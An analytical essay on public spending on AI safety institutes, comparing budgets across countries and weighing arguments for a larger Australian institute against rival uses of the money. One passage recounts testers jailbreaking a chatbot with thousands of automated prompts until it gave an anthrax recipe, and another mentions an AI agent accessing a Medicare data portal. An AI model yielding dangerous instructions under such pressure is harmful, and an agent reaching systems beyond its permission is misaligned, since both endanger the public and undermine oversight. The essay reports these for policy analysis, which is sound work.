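# Public spending on AI safety: how small the budgets are and what influence they buy

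## What governments spend on AI safety and how to measure it

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises ministers, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India and Australia followed. The European Union gave similar work to its AI Office, which is also a regulator. These bodies are small. The British institute has a little over 100 technical staff and a planned budget of £60 million a year, and the Australian institute has about A$7.5 million a year.

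People who study AI policy disagree about whether such sums make sense. Some see them as a bargain, because governments together spend so little that a modest sum is a large share of the world's public capacity in AI safety, and it may buy early access to new models and a say in technical standards. Others would spend the money on something else, or think that influence over AI companies comes from legal power and hardly at all from budgets. All of them rely on government spending figures that are easy to misread.

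### What an institute does, and what counts as safety spending

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a survey by a Washington think tank, lists nine functions an institute may have: carrying out technical research, building testing tools, testing models, writing standards and guidelines, publicising its findings, convening researchers and companies, promoting its guidelines abroad, investigating breaches of domestic law, and encouraging innovation. Most of the bodies surveyed planned to concentrate on the first seven, and only the EU's had a regulatory role. The US centre (formally the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) sits inside the national standards agency, the Japanese institute inside an agency that promotes information technology, and the Singaporean one inside a university.

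Testing is the most distinctive of these jobs. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes first-hand how four of the British institute's experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first. The testers then used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it produced a recipe. The institute passes such findings to the company, which tries to close the gap. This work mainly needs skilled people, computing time and access to the model, which the company usually grants voluntarily.

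When comparing countries, safety spending includes testing models, research into their risks, grants for outside research into those risks, and supervision of the companies that build the models. It excludes subsidies for computing, programmes to spread the use of AI, and general cyber defence, because a government might well pay for all of those even if nobody worried about advanced models.

Some spending is only partly for safety. Britain's AI Security Institute says on its website that it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The institute's own use is a safety cost, but the £1.5 billion is the price of a whole national research facility. No published figure gives the cost of the institute's share, so the British budget in the comparisons below is probably a little too low.

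### How announcements mislead

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) itemises the AI security package of about £600 million that the UK set out in October 2026. The institute gets £120 million of it. Another £165 million is for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A further £60 million goes into a fund that invests in British AI companies. A reader who saw only the headline of Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) might think that Britain had found ten times the institute's annual budget for AI safety.

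A fifth of the headline figure is safety spending under the definition above. This excludes the biosecurity money, because the planned laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats rather than examine AI models. One could argue for including it, since AI help with bioweapons is among the risks that worry the institute, and that would bring the share to just under half.

The £120 million also has no stated time period. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year and raise the institute's annual budget by half, whereas spending it all in one year would triple that year's budget.

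The same package comes with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the final amount may be lower. A credit lets the holder use a company's models without paying, and its value is based on a price the company sets. Credits can't be used to pay salaries or rent laboratories, and they cost the company less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity. HM Treasury lists them separately from the £165 million. Adding the full £200 million would give a biosecurity programme of £365 million, but more than half of that would be credits usable only with the two companies' models.

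Probably the most common mistake is comparing sums that cover different periods. The New York Times reported £360 million of British government money (about $480 million) alongside roughly $10 million for the US centre. The American sum covers one year, while the British sum has no stated period and would last six years at £60 million a year. The ratio between the two sums is 48 to one, but at that annual rate Britain would be outspending the United States by about eight to one.

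The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, ran into the same difficulty two years earlier. Its *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024) ranked the United States last among five funders by total money announced, but "middling at best" once it converted the totals to annual sums. The group had to assume a five-year period for the EU, which had not specified one. Canada's C$50 million pledge posed a similar problem. CSIS recorded it in 2024 with no period, and it works out to C$10 million a year only if we use the five-year figure given later.

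Governments also announce the same money more than once. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the British programme for building up and spreading AI, of which £240 million was for the institute. The same £240 million appears in the science ministry's research plans (DSIT, 2025) as £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Adding the action plan's funding to the institute's budget for those years therefore counts £240 million twice.

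The institute still advertises £66 million per financial year on its website. That was right for 2025/26, but the amount in those research plans for the following years is 9% lower before inflation. DSIT describes it as enough to maintain current operations.

Other AI spending can be mistaken for safety spending because of how it is presented. In June 2026, a minister in the House of Lords answered a question about the national security implications of AI by mentioning the institute's early access to two models and then going straight on to £1.6 billion of investment (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That sum consists of £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. The £500 million is also part of the £2 billion action plan, and DSIT (2026) mentions it again in its annual report, where it is correctly kept separate from the institute.

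Grant figures also need careful reading. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2026) described the Alignment Project as a funding consortium distributing up to £27 million for research. Because that is the consortium's total, it can't be counted as one government's spending. The institute's website lists more than £15 million in grants alongside the £66 million budget but doesn't show whether the grants come out of that budget.

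DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, the document in which the ministry asks Parliament for money, doesn't settle such questions, because the subhead that includes AI also includes broadband, the communications regulator and the data protection regulator. The institute's money may become even harder to trace, because Andy Burnham's new government has decided to disband DSIT, according to Computer Weekly.

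### The budgets

The British figures are official. The Australian figures come from a Senate committee hearing that Dudley-Nicholson covered for the news agency AAP in *AI on a budget*. Most of the others depend on an August 2026 survey of institutes on veda.ng, a personal website whose author took care to separate cash from pledges. These are the weakest figures in the table. "Undisclosed" means that none of these sources gives a figure.

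**Annual budgets and staff, latest figures as of December 2026**

| Body | Annual budget, local currency | US dollars | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60m in 2026/27 (£66m in 2025/26), before the £120m announced in October 2026 | about $80m | over 100 technical staff | DSIT; AI Security Institute |
| United States | about $15m in fiscal 2026: up to $10m appropriated, the rest from a loan | about $15m | undisclosed | veda.ng |
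| Australia | A$7.5m on average (A$29.9m over four years) | about $5m | undisclosed; recruiting | Dudley-Nicholson |
| Canada | C$10m on average (C$50m over five years) | about $7m | undisclosed | Dudley-Nicholson; CSIS |
| European Union | undisclosed; €46.5m to set up the AI Office in 2024 | about $53m, once | over 125 in the whole AI Office | veda.ng |
| Japan | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 23 | veda.ng |
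| South Korea | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | veda.ng |
| Singapore | S$10m | about $8m | undisclosed | veda.ng |
| India | undisclosed; ₹204.6m in total for a "Safe & Trusted AI" programme | about $2m in total | undisclosed | veda.ng |

The dollar figures are approximate. They convert pounds at $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026, and Canadian dollars at the rate CSIS used in 2024. The other exchange rates are round numbers: 67 US cents to the Australian dollar, 77 US cents to the Singapore dollar, $1.15 to the euro and 90 rupees to the US dollar.

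Several rows count different things. The AI Office's 125 people include lawyers and officials who enforce the EU's AI Act, and CSIS expected only about 50 to work in the Office's AI safety unit. The EU moved the €46.5 million from elsewhere, so it added nothing to total spending. India's programme receives 0.2% of the national AI budget. South Korea's 2026 budget for AI of every kind is ₩10.1 trillion, but veda.ng rightly does not treat industrial policy as an institute's running costs.

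In 2024 CSIS put most annual budgets at around $10 million, with Britain far ahead at about £50 million. The data have gaps, but two years later the known budgets outside Britain are still between $5 million and $15 million, despite very large advances in what the models can do.

### Four yardsticks

There are four common ways to judge whether a sum like this is large or small. Australia is a convenient case to work through.

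*Budget share* is spending on AI safety divided by total government spending in the same year. The Australian institute has A$29.9 million over four years, or A$7.475 million a year. Against federal spending of about A$735 billion, that is 0.001%, or one dollar in every 98,000. The rounded percentage would be the same if the total were A$50 billion higher or lower. Budget share shows whether a government could afford this amount, or several times as much, with little effect on its overall budget. It is a poor guide to whether the money is enough, since almost any small agency's budget is tiny compared with spending on pensions and hospitals. Comparisons between countries also need some care, because Australia's federal total leaves out most spending by the states, whereas the usual British total includes local government.

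*Spending per head* is the same sum divided by population. With about 28 million people, Australia spends 27 Australian cents per person per year, or 18 US cents. This measure shows whether countries of different sizes are making a similar effort, and it changes the ranking. Singapore, with about six million people, spends roughly $1.30 a head, slightly more than Britain. Canada and Australia spend nearly the same amount per head. But testing a model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one, so spending per head is a better guide to fairness between taxpayers than to capability.

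*Capacity share* is one country's spending on AI safety divided by what all governments spend on it. It measures how much one country's decision changes the world's public effort, and arguments for small early investments depend on it. The table has annual budget figures for five countries (Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and Singapore), which add up to about $115 million. Australia's $5 million is 4% of that, but this is an upper limit because the total leaves out the EU, Japan, South Korea, India and others. If they together spend $60 million a year, Australia's share falls below 3%.

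The *ratio to private AI investment* compares public safety spending with what companies invest in building and selling the technology. Forecasts for 2026 put the combined investment of five US technology companies at over $700 billion, or about $80 million for every hour of the year. The British institute's annual budget therefore equals one hour of that investment, and the Australian institute's equals a little under four minutes.

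| Yardstick | Australia | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget share | 0.001% | 0.004–0.005% | 0.0002% |
| Spending per head | $0.18 | $1.15 | $0.04 |
| Capacity share, of the known $115m | 4% | 70% | 13% |
| Private investment by the five companies per public dollar | $140,000 | $8,700 | $47,000 |

The British entries assume total government spending of about £1.3 trillion and a population of about 70 million, and the American entries assume about $7 trillion and 340 million people.

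The ratio to private spending is the most striking of the four and the easiest to misuse. Most of the $700 billion buys chips, buildings and power. A tester needs access to the finished model and enough computing power to test it, and the cost of these does not rise in proportion to the cost of the data centre. The ratio also excludes what the companies spend on their own safety teams.

Yet private money directly affects a public institute through wages. According to The New York Times, staff below the senior leadership of the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. When companies bid up salaries for the few people who can do this work, a public institute with a flat budget can hire fewer of them.

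The result also depends on which private spending is used as the denominator. The Center for AI Policy compared each country's safety funding with private AI investment in that country. The United States looks worst by this measure because so much of the industry is there, while a country with few AI companies can look good even if it spends little on safety. National investment is the right denominator for judging whether a government is matching the industry it hosts, but companies' worldwide spending is better for judging whether governments as a whole can keep up with the technology, since people in every country use the same models.

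### Where "16 times" comes from

Critics of the Australian budget often compare it with Britain's, which Dudley-Nicholson put at A$120 million a year. That matches £60 million at two Australian dollars to the pound. The claim that Britain spends "16 times" as much comes from dividing A$120 million by Australia's A$7.475 million.

The arithmetic is correct and compares annual budgets with annual budgets, but the result depends on the year chosen. The Australian institute had only A$3.5 million of its funding in the financial year of the hearing, and Britain spent 34 times that amount. If Britain's extra £120 million covers four years, the ratio of its spending to the Australian average rises to 24.

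The gap shrinks when spending is adjusted for the size of the country. Britain has about two and a half times as many people as Australia, so it spends between six and seven times as much per head. As a share of the budget, it spends between four and five times as much. The multiple of 16 is the right one for comparing how much testing each institute can do, because a model is no cheaper to test in Canberra than in London. The smaller multiples are better for judging whether Australia is doing its part, and even by those it is well behind.

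The measures differ most when a government considers spending more. If Australia added A$30 million (about US$20 million) a year, its institute's share of the federal budget would rise from 0.001% to 0.005%, a change too small to show up in any treasury forecast. The five companies would invest the same amount in 15 minutes. But the institute's share of the known public capacity would rise from 4% to between 18% and 19%, ahead of the United States at its present level.

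## The case for a small, early investment

The Australian MP Kate Chaney (2026) asked for an increase about three times as large as that in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article published in April on the website Pearls and Irritations. She wants the Australian institute to have up to A$100 million a year, 13 times its present average and not far below Britain's A$120 million. She calls the sum "a rounding error against a $735 billion budget".

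The charity Good Ancestors had made a similar request for less money fifteen months earlier, before the institute existed. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) put the cost at A$8 million to A$50 million a year. The government settled on A$7.5 million, just below the bottom of that range, and Chaney's figure is twice the top.

Chaney doesn't break the A$100 million down into staff, computing and grants. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal to enlarge the US centre, gives a rough idea of what the money would buy. It estimates running costs at US$67 million to US$155 million a year, plus US$155 million to US$275 million to set the centre up with high-security computing. A$100 million is about US$67 million, so it would cover a year of running the cheapest version and none of the set-up.

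The case for a small, early investment rests on five claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false. Governments spend so little on AI safety that a modest sum has a large effect. An institute with capable staff gets early access to new models. Countries that start early have more say in technical standards. Experts inside government help ministers avoid rules that are too weak or too strict. AI testing companies set up near credible public institutions.

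### A neglected field

Governments spend little on AI safety. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, compared several institutes' budgets with the US$19 billion that OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2025. The five known annual budgets for public institutes total about $115 million, or 0.6% of OpenAI's R&D spending.

Public spending on AI safety is so small that Chaney's proposal would make Australia the source of 38% of the known total, which would rise to about $177 million. If the governments that don't publish a figure spend $60 million between them, Australia's share would be 28%, which is still large for a country with 0.3% of the world's people.

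Governments have a good economic reason for neglecting AI safety. People in every country use the same models, so everyone benefits when one government finds a dangerous fault and the company fixes it. That government pays the whole cost of the work but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each government is tempted to leave the job to others. If everybody's safety counts equally, the shared benefit is a strong argument for spending more. It is less persuasive to a treasurer who answers only to Australians and could wait for Britain to do the testing. Chaney therefore needs the claims about access, standards, rules and industry, because those benefits would come to Australia in particular.

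A middle power (a wealthy, diplomatically influential state other than the United States or China) also does not need to copy Britain. Catching up in safety research that others already do well is expensive. Such a country may do better to fund work that no company or large government has taken on, such as collecting reports of AI incidents, monitoring AI companies from outside, or forecasting what models will soon be able to do. Even A$10 million a year might make it the leading funder in a niche like these.

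This case assumes that more money produces more safety work. If skilled testers are scarce, an Australian institute that recruited from London would raise Australia's share of world spending without adding to the world's supply of testers. Money also doesn't remove every obstacle to hiring. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that 139 professionals in AI safety and policy polled by Good Ancestors were excited about the new institute but warned that too much red tape could keep the best people from applying. To show that this spending is effective because the field is neglected, advocates would need evidence that an institute can hire people who would otherwise be doing something less useful.

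### Capability and access

Chaney points out that the British institute gets 16 times as much money as the Australian one. As a result, she writes, it sees new models early, including Anthropic's Mythos, which has serious implications for cyber security and which Australia had no chance to test. She adds that AI developers have told her how much they respect the British team.

Companies plausibly have a reason to give outside testers early access if the testers find faults that company staff missed, keep secrets and work quickly. That takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. In Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*, Alexander Saeri, who researches AI risk at the University of Queensland and MIT, said that the Australian institute would need funding for both. The relationship may deepen over time. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that it also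 gets privileged access to companies' development approaches and supports their safety decisions.

Still, one country is weak evidence for saying "as a result." Britain differs from Australia in ways besides budget. It started two years earlier, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers. Better evidence would be an institute that companies gave access after its budget rose, or one that a company turned away because it lacked the staff to do anything useful.

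A country with a small budget can still take part in joint safety testing. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*, Australia has contributed to several joint exercises, including tests of how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud. These exercises give a country a good deal less than access to a model before its release would, but taking part costs much less than A$100 million a year.

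Britain's success might even make it harder for the next country to get access to companies' models. A company with little time before a release gains a lot from one good outside team, but less from a second team that runs the same tests. The Australian institute would have a better claim to access if it could do something the British one can't, which is another reason to specialise rather than copy.

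### Early standards and lasting reputations

Chaney writes that global standards "are being shaped now" and that reputation in this field "is built early and reinforced over time", but she gives no example of either. Greg Sadler, the head of Good Ancestors, made a similar argument in Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, warning that Australia was quickly running out of time to gain influence. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who fears that Australia will have "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future".

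The influence gained from an early start might last. For example, whoever writes the first good test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons could keep some influence over later tests. Once other institutes and companies have adopted the first test, they want to compare each new model with the old results, which makes it hard to switch to a different one. This is a hypothesis about AI testing, and the evidence for it would be cases in which a small country's early technical work entered an international standard and stayed there, even though larger countries would have preferred something else.

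Australia also started late, announcing its institute in November 2025, two years after Britain and the United States. If early reputations last, other countries already have them, and A$100 million buys less influence now than it would have in 2023. If reputations fade because each generation of models needs new tests, a latecomer can catch up but has to keep spending to maintain its position. Australia's best chance of gaining influence is probably in areas where nobody has settled on a method yet.

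Sadler also argues that a country without its own testers relies on what its allies choose to share, and that such dependence has become a bargaining chip in other areas of security. A national institute would reduce that risk even if it were set up late, though it would still depend on AI companies for access to their models.

### Expertise against bad rules

Chaney worries that policymakers without technical advice will be too cautious and "inadvertently crush a huge industry". Good Ancestors is more concerned about oversight that is too weak. It cites the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The commission recommended more technical expertise in overseeing automated systems. Someone who can measure what a model does should make fewer mistakes of both kinds, so the argument appeals both to people who want more regulation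 and to people who want less.

Others have made similar proposals. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wants a national scientific body to track what advanced AI can do, so that rules can adapt as it changes. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends that Congress give the US centre a permanent legal basis and well-paid, nonpartisan experts.

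The most concrete use for such experts appears in the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), an inquiry by the Australian government's independent economic adviser. The Commission warns that badly designed regulation could stifle AI, and it wants AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It asks every review of gaps in the law to work out how much harm AI could add in a specific use, compared with the situation without it. Someone has to test the systems to find that out, because lawyers can't determine it from legislation alone.

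The value of the advice depends on whether it changes a decision. When Chaney wrote, the Australian government had already chosen to rely mainly on existing laws, so the heavy-handed regulation she feared wasn't imminent. But by November 2026, the government was proposing a regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. This is probably the best support for paying early, because a government that makes rules soon after an incident has no time to recruit and train the experts it needs. A few million dollars a year is also little compared with what a bad law costs when it applies to the whole economy.

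The advocates still need an example of a rule that became lighter or stricter because of an institute's findings, and a rough estimate of what the change was worth.

### A home for the testing industry

According to Chaney's article, businesses in testing, validation and compliance tend to cluster in places with strong institutions and credible oversight. Good Ancestors, a charity, puts the world market for "AI assurance technology" (tools and services for checking that AI works as it should) at $276 billion by 2030. It thinks Australia's experience with mine safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity would help the country win a share.

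The best evidence for a cluster comes from Britain. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) reports government estimates of 524 firms supplying AI assurance, with revenue of just over £1 billion. Relative to the size of the economy, this market is bigger than those in the United States, Germany or France. The firms employ over 12,000 people, and Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* gives a projection of £6.5 billion by 2035. DSIT's *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, the study behind these figures, compares AI assurance with cyber security assurance, which is already worth nearly £4 billion to the British economy.

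The institute is unlikely to have brought those firms to Britain. ICAEW reported the count in March 2025, 16 months after Britain announced its institute, and 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance. The other 440 do it alongside other work, and many must have been in business long before the announcement. A country with large auditing, legal and financial sectors would probably have many such firms anyway. To credit the institute, one would need counts from before and after it opened, and a comparison with a similar country without an institute.

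The $276 billion forecast looks too high. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* covers a forecast by the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, which expects companies to spend nearly $8 billion on securing AI systems in 2030, out of perhaps $400 billion on enterprise AI. Gartner (2026) expects spending on AI security to reach almost $7.7 billion as early as 2028. Security is only one part of assurance, so these forecasts don't directly refute the larger one. But $276 billion would equal more than two thirds of Dell'Oro's figure for all enterprise AI, and it is hard to believe that companies will spend that much on assurance.

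A more modest estimate is based on Britain's assurance industry. An Australian industry of the same size per head would have revenue of about £400 million, or A$800 million, which is eight times Chaney's budget. However, that revenue isn't all a gain to the country, because most of the industry's workers would otherwise have had other jobs.

### The break-even sum

Chaney mentions estimates that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030. At a cost of A$100 million, the institute would pay for itself if it raised that gain by about 0.09%.

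The A$115 billion comes from Microsoft's *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia’s economy by 2030*, which presents a study by the company and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry association. Technology Decisions' *Generative AI pegged to contribute billions to economy* (2023) dates the study to July 2023, well before today's AI agents. It is the result for fast adoption, the most optimistic of three scenarios. Even so, the sum comes out well with much lower estimates:

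| Estimate of the yearly gain from AI | Gain | Rise that would cover A$100m |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors, upper end, 2030 | A$600bn | 0.02% |
| Microsoft, fast adoption, 2030 | A$115bn | 0.09% |
| Microsoft, medium adoption, 2030 | A$75bn | 0.13% |
| Microsoft, slow adoption, 2030 | A$45bn | 0.22% |
| Productivity Commission, lower end, after a decade | A$26bn | 0.38% |

The Productivity Commission's main estimate, A$116 billion of extra GDP "over the next decade", is almost the same as Microsoft's. The figure appears to be a yearly gain reached after ten years, not a ten-year total, because the Commission starts from a 4.3% rise in labour productivity, and 4.3% of a roughly A$2.7 trillion economy is A$116 billion. EY's *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia* gives a similar range, A$95 billion to A$116 billion, with the productivity gains arriving by 2036. On this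 reading, Australia gets roughly what Microsoft promised, but about five years later. If the A$116 billion is a ten-year total, the average is A$11.6 billion a year and the institute would have to raise it by 0.9%.

In a similar calculation, Good Ancestors says its proposed A$8–50 million is 0.001% to 0.1% of the yearly benefits from accelerated adoption. The low figure comes from dividing the smallest cost by the largest benefit (A$8 million by A$600 billion), and the high figure from dividing the largest cost by the smallest benefit (A$50 million by A$45 billion). But A$45 billion is the benefit Microsoft expects from *slow* adoption, so at least part of the gain would arrive without any acceleration.

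This calculation is weak evidence for the institute, mainly because it assumes the effect it is supposed to demonstrate. It gives the size of the effect the institute would need to have, but no reason to expect one. The true effect on adoption could be zero, or negative for a while if the institute published alarming results and people became more reluctant to use AI.

Good Ancestors argues that an AI safety institute would make people more confident in AI, so they would adopt it faster. It reports that 69% of Australians are apprehensive about AI, the highest level of any country, and that lack of trust is the main barrier to adoption. By Microsoft's estimates, fast adoption would be worth A$115 billion by 2030, 156% more than the A$45 billion from slow adoption. On these numbers, the institute would have to move the country only 0.14% of the way from the slow scenario to the fast one to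 cover its cost. But it is doubtful that the institute would raise public confidence. Most people will never hear of it, and someone who worries that a chatbot will get their tax return wrong may not be reassured by tests for help with bioweapons. Responsible AI is also only one of four areas where Microsoft identifies barriers to adoption, along with technology capability, enterprise readiness, and awareness and skills.

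Almost any small programme would pass the same test, so the test doesn't help in choosing between them. If the government spent A$100 million a year teaching small businesses to use AI, that programme would also need to raise the benefits by only 0.09%, and it would have a more direct way of doing so. Faster broadband or a tax break for software would pass too. No one could check the result afterwards either, because the gap between Microsoft's slow and fast scenarios is A$70 billion, or 700 times the institute's proposed budget.

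The investment also poses a fiscal problem, because the treasury pays the cost while the benefits go to the whole economy. If the government collects about a quarter of any extra income in tax, the institute would have to raise the gain from AI by 0.35% for the budget to break even.

This calculation may undervalue the institute because its main purpose is to prevent harm, which the A$115 billion does not measure. A better calculation would estimate how much the institute reduces the chance of a disaster. If an AI-assisted attack would cost Australia A$10 billion, the institute pays for itself by cutting the yearly probability of an attack by one percentage point. If the attack would cost A$100 billion, a tenth of a point is enough. These figures are only illustrations, and this calculation also assumes that the institute works. But researchers could gather evidence on that, for instance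 by counting the serious faults that testers find and companies then fix.

### Affordable or worthwhile?

A$100 million is 0.014% of Australia's A$735 billion federal budget. It is fair to call this a "rounding error" in the sense that Australia can afford it without raising any tax, but its size has no bearing on whether the institute is worth the money. The budget has room for 7,350 programmes of this size, so approving each of them because it was small would use up the whole budget.

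The comparison also makes the request look smaller than it would to the ministers who decide. Most of the budget goes to pensions, health care and other commitments that are hard to change, so new programmes mostly compete with each other. *Federal Budget 2026-27*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons, lists the year's main digital measures. The largest is A$654.3 million over four years for the security of the government's Digital ID system. Another A$198.1 million goes to business registers and data sharing, and A$160.4 million to cyber security at Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits. Chaney's institute would cost A$400 million over four years, more than the last two measures combined.

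The best reply relies on diminishing returns instead of budget share. In most fields, the first money pays for the most valuable work. The argument therefore depends on how little the *world* spends on AI safety, not on the size of Australia's budget.

Suppose that each doubling of the world's public capacity in a field is worth the same amount, V. If present spending is C, an extra sum x is then worth V × log₂((C + x)/C). Chaney's proposal would add about $62 million to the known $115 million, which is 62% of a doubling. Adding the same sum to a field that already has $10 billion would be 0.9% of a doubling. If a doubling is equally valuable in both fields, the money would do about 70 times as much good in AI safety.

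This is a much better argument than calling the budget a rounding error, and a sensible person might put AI safety ahead of larger, more familiar programmes because of it. But the factor of 70 depends on several assumptions.

The calculation starts from $115 million in public spending, but AI companies, universities and charities also pay for safety work. If 1% of OpenAI's research spending in 2025 went to safety, that would be $190 million, more than all the known public budgets together. Adding it to the $115 million cuts the value of Chaney's proposal from 62% of a doubling to 27%. Advocates can answer that a company's own tests are no substitute for independent ones. This seems right, but the argument is less convincing for basic research, where a good method is useful whoever pays for it.

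The formula also assumes that the first dollar is the most useful. But an institute may need a certain number of specialists and a secure computing system before it can do serious tests. Below that point, each extra dollar would be more useful than the one before, and spreading money over many tiny institutes would waste it. This would favour A$100 million over A$7.5 million, as Chaney would like, but it would also favour giving the money to an institute that already has the staff and equipment.

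Spending more on a neglected field doesn't always achieve much. Governments sometimes spend little on a problem because they haven't noticed it, and sometimes because nobody knows how to make progress. Institutes do find faults that companies then try to fix, so AI testing isn't hopeless, but the size of the budget doesn't show how much risk those fixes remove. Neglect is a good reason to look hard at AI safety and to fund a first few years of work, though it doesn't establish that A$100 million is the right amount.

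### How long a large share lasts

Australia would have 38% of the known public capacity only while other governments kept their budgets the same. The table shows how its share would change if it spent A$100 million (US$67 million) and other governments raised their budgets.

| What other governments do | Their known spending | Australia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $110m | 38% |
| Britain spreads its extra £120m over four years | $150m | 31% |
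| All of them double their budgets | $220m | 23% |
| The US centre grows to $155m a year | $250m | 21% |
| The US centre grows and Britain spreads its extra money | $290m | 19% |

Budgets outside Britain changed little between 2024 and 2026, so a country that had funded a large share of public AI safety spending in 2024 would have kept most of that share for two years. Britain's October announcement suggests that this period may be ending. The United States could shrink other countries' shares by itself, since the top of the range that the Federation of American Scientists proposed is more than all known public budgets today combined.

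Whether the decline matters depends on why Australia is spending the money. The decline is good news for global safety, because the world has more testers and Australia still contributes. But it reduces Australia's influence unless the early years produced something lasting, such as tests that others still use or a company's habit of sending its models to Canberra. Otherwise, Australia would have to keep raising its budget along with everyone else's to maintain its influence. If the others doubled their budgets, keeping a 38% share would cost A$200 million a year.

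## The case for spending the money elsewhere

A middle power that must keep raising its safety budget just to hold its influence might do better to stop trying to influence AI companies. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, came close to that conclusion in January 2026. Leicht takes the risks of advanced AI seriously and writes for other people who do. He argues that safety advocates outside the United States and China worry about how companies build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), though their governments can hardly affect this, and neglect how their own countries will cope once the models arrive.

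The argument for spending the money elsewhere is about opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money, staff or political attention. The argument can be right even if safety institutes do useful work.

### Why Leicht would give up on steering development

Leicht describes how advocates have tried to use middle powers to influence American developers by promoting safety laws in the EU and Britain, lobbying governments to press Washington, and seeking signatures for an international treaty. He thinks these efforts fail because a company that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government to fight it. His main example is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement has been delayed several times. He expects even less from a call at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI, since the UN can't force a major power to do anything.

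He also expects foreign regulation to get harder. Rules for a large consumer market can change what companies do worldwide, as Europe's data protection law did. But he thinks this works best when mid-level officials settle the details before politicians take much interest. AI is now too prominent for that, and the US government closely watches what other countries demand of US technology companies.

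The attempt also has drawbacks. American opponents of AI safety can dismiss it as "European-style" regulation. Advocates in a middle power who want their government to use up its leverage with Washington for the world's benefit seem indifferent to the national interest. Leicht considers this loss of credibility a bigger problem than limited talent and funding, because ministers then ignore these advocates on subjects where they could help, such as national defence and the economy.

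Most of this criticism concerns laws and treaties. Leicht doesn't discuss safety institutes or their budgets, and an institute that tests a model with the company's consent should provoke much less resistance than a law. Other researchers are more hopeful about governance. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends several routes to more control over AI. Chatham House also counts leadership in regulation and governance, along with chipmaking and cheap energy, among the things that can raise a middle power's standing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, although it criticizes Europe for relying far too heavily on regulation.

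An institute also produces knowledge that Leicht's own programme needs, because a government can't protect its hospitals and banks very well against AI-assisted attacks unless it knows which attacks the newest models make easier. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht complains that leaders of middle powers underestimate AI progress, and that visits from the heads of AI companies have made many European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspect a sales pitch. He wants the message to come from people without a stake in the sale, and government testers fit that description well.

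Leicht's argument is more convincing about the limits of fixing individual models. He thinks harmful capabilities will inevitably spread, and Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost very little and are nearly as capable as the best models. If the British institute helps an American company repair a safeguard, an attacker can switch to a downloaded model that lacks it. Better protection for a water system helps no matter which model the attacker uses. This is a good reason to shift some effort towards defence, but a weaker reason to stop testing, because a test that reveals a dangerous capability months before downloadable models have it gives defenders those months to prepare.

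### The rival uses

Leicht argues for spending on defence because he expects criminals to target the rich populations of middle powers for exploitation, blackmail and terrorism, and those countries' governments to react slowly. A government that can't regulate the models has little choice but to pay for protection. He wants to develop defensive technology faster, and he thinks European rearmament offers a chance to fund it.

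He also worries about income. When AI replaces workers in the United States, the government can tax the companies that profit and give some of the money to the people who lost their jobs. In a middle power, the revenue may go to American companies that the local treasury can't easily tax. Brookings would respond by building up industrial AI in hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. It wants governments in Europe, Japan and South Korea to commit part of their purchasing to one another's suppliers. EU public authorities already spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Redirecting a thousandth of that would give these suppliers €2 billion without any new public spending.

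Domestic computing and AI companies are probably the most popular use of public money, though researchers doubt that funding them can make a country independent. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, written for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Liu (2026) calls total self-reliance an illusion. Japan's Noetra, a project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so it will still depend on US export policy. Liu recommends small coalitions in which each country contributes a part of the supply chain that the others need.

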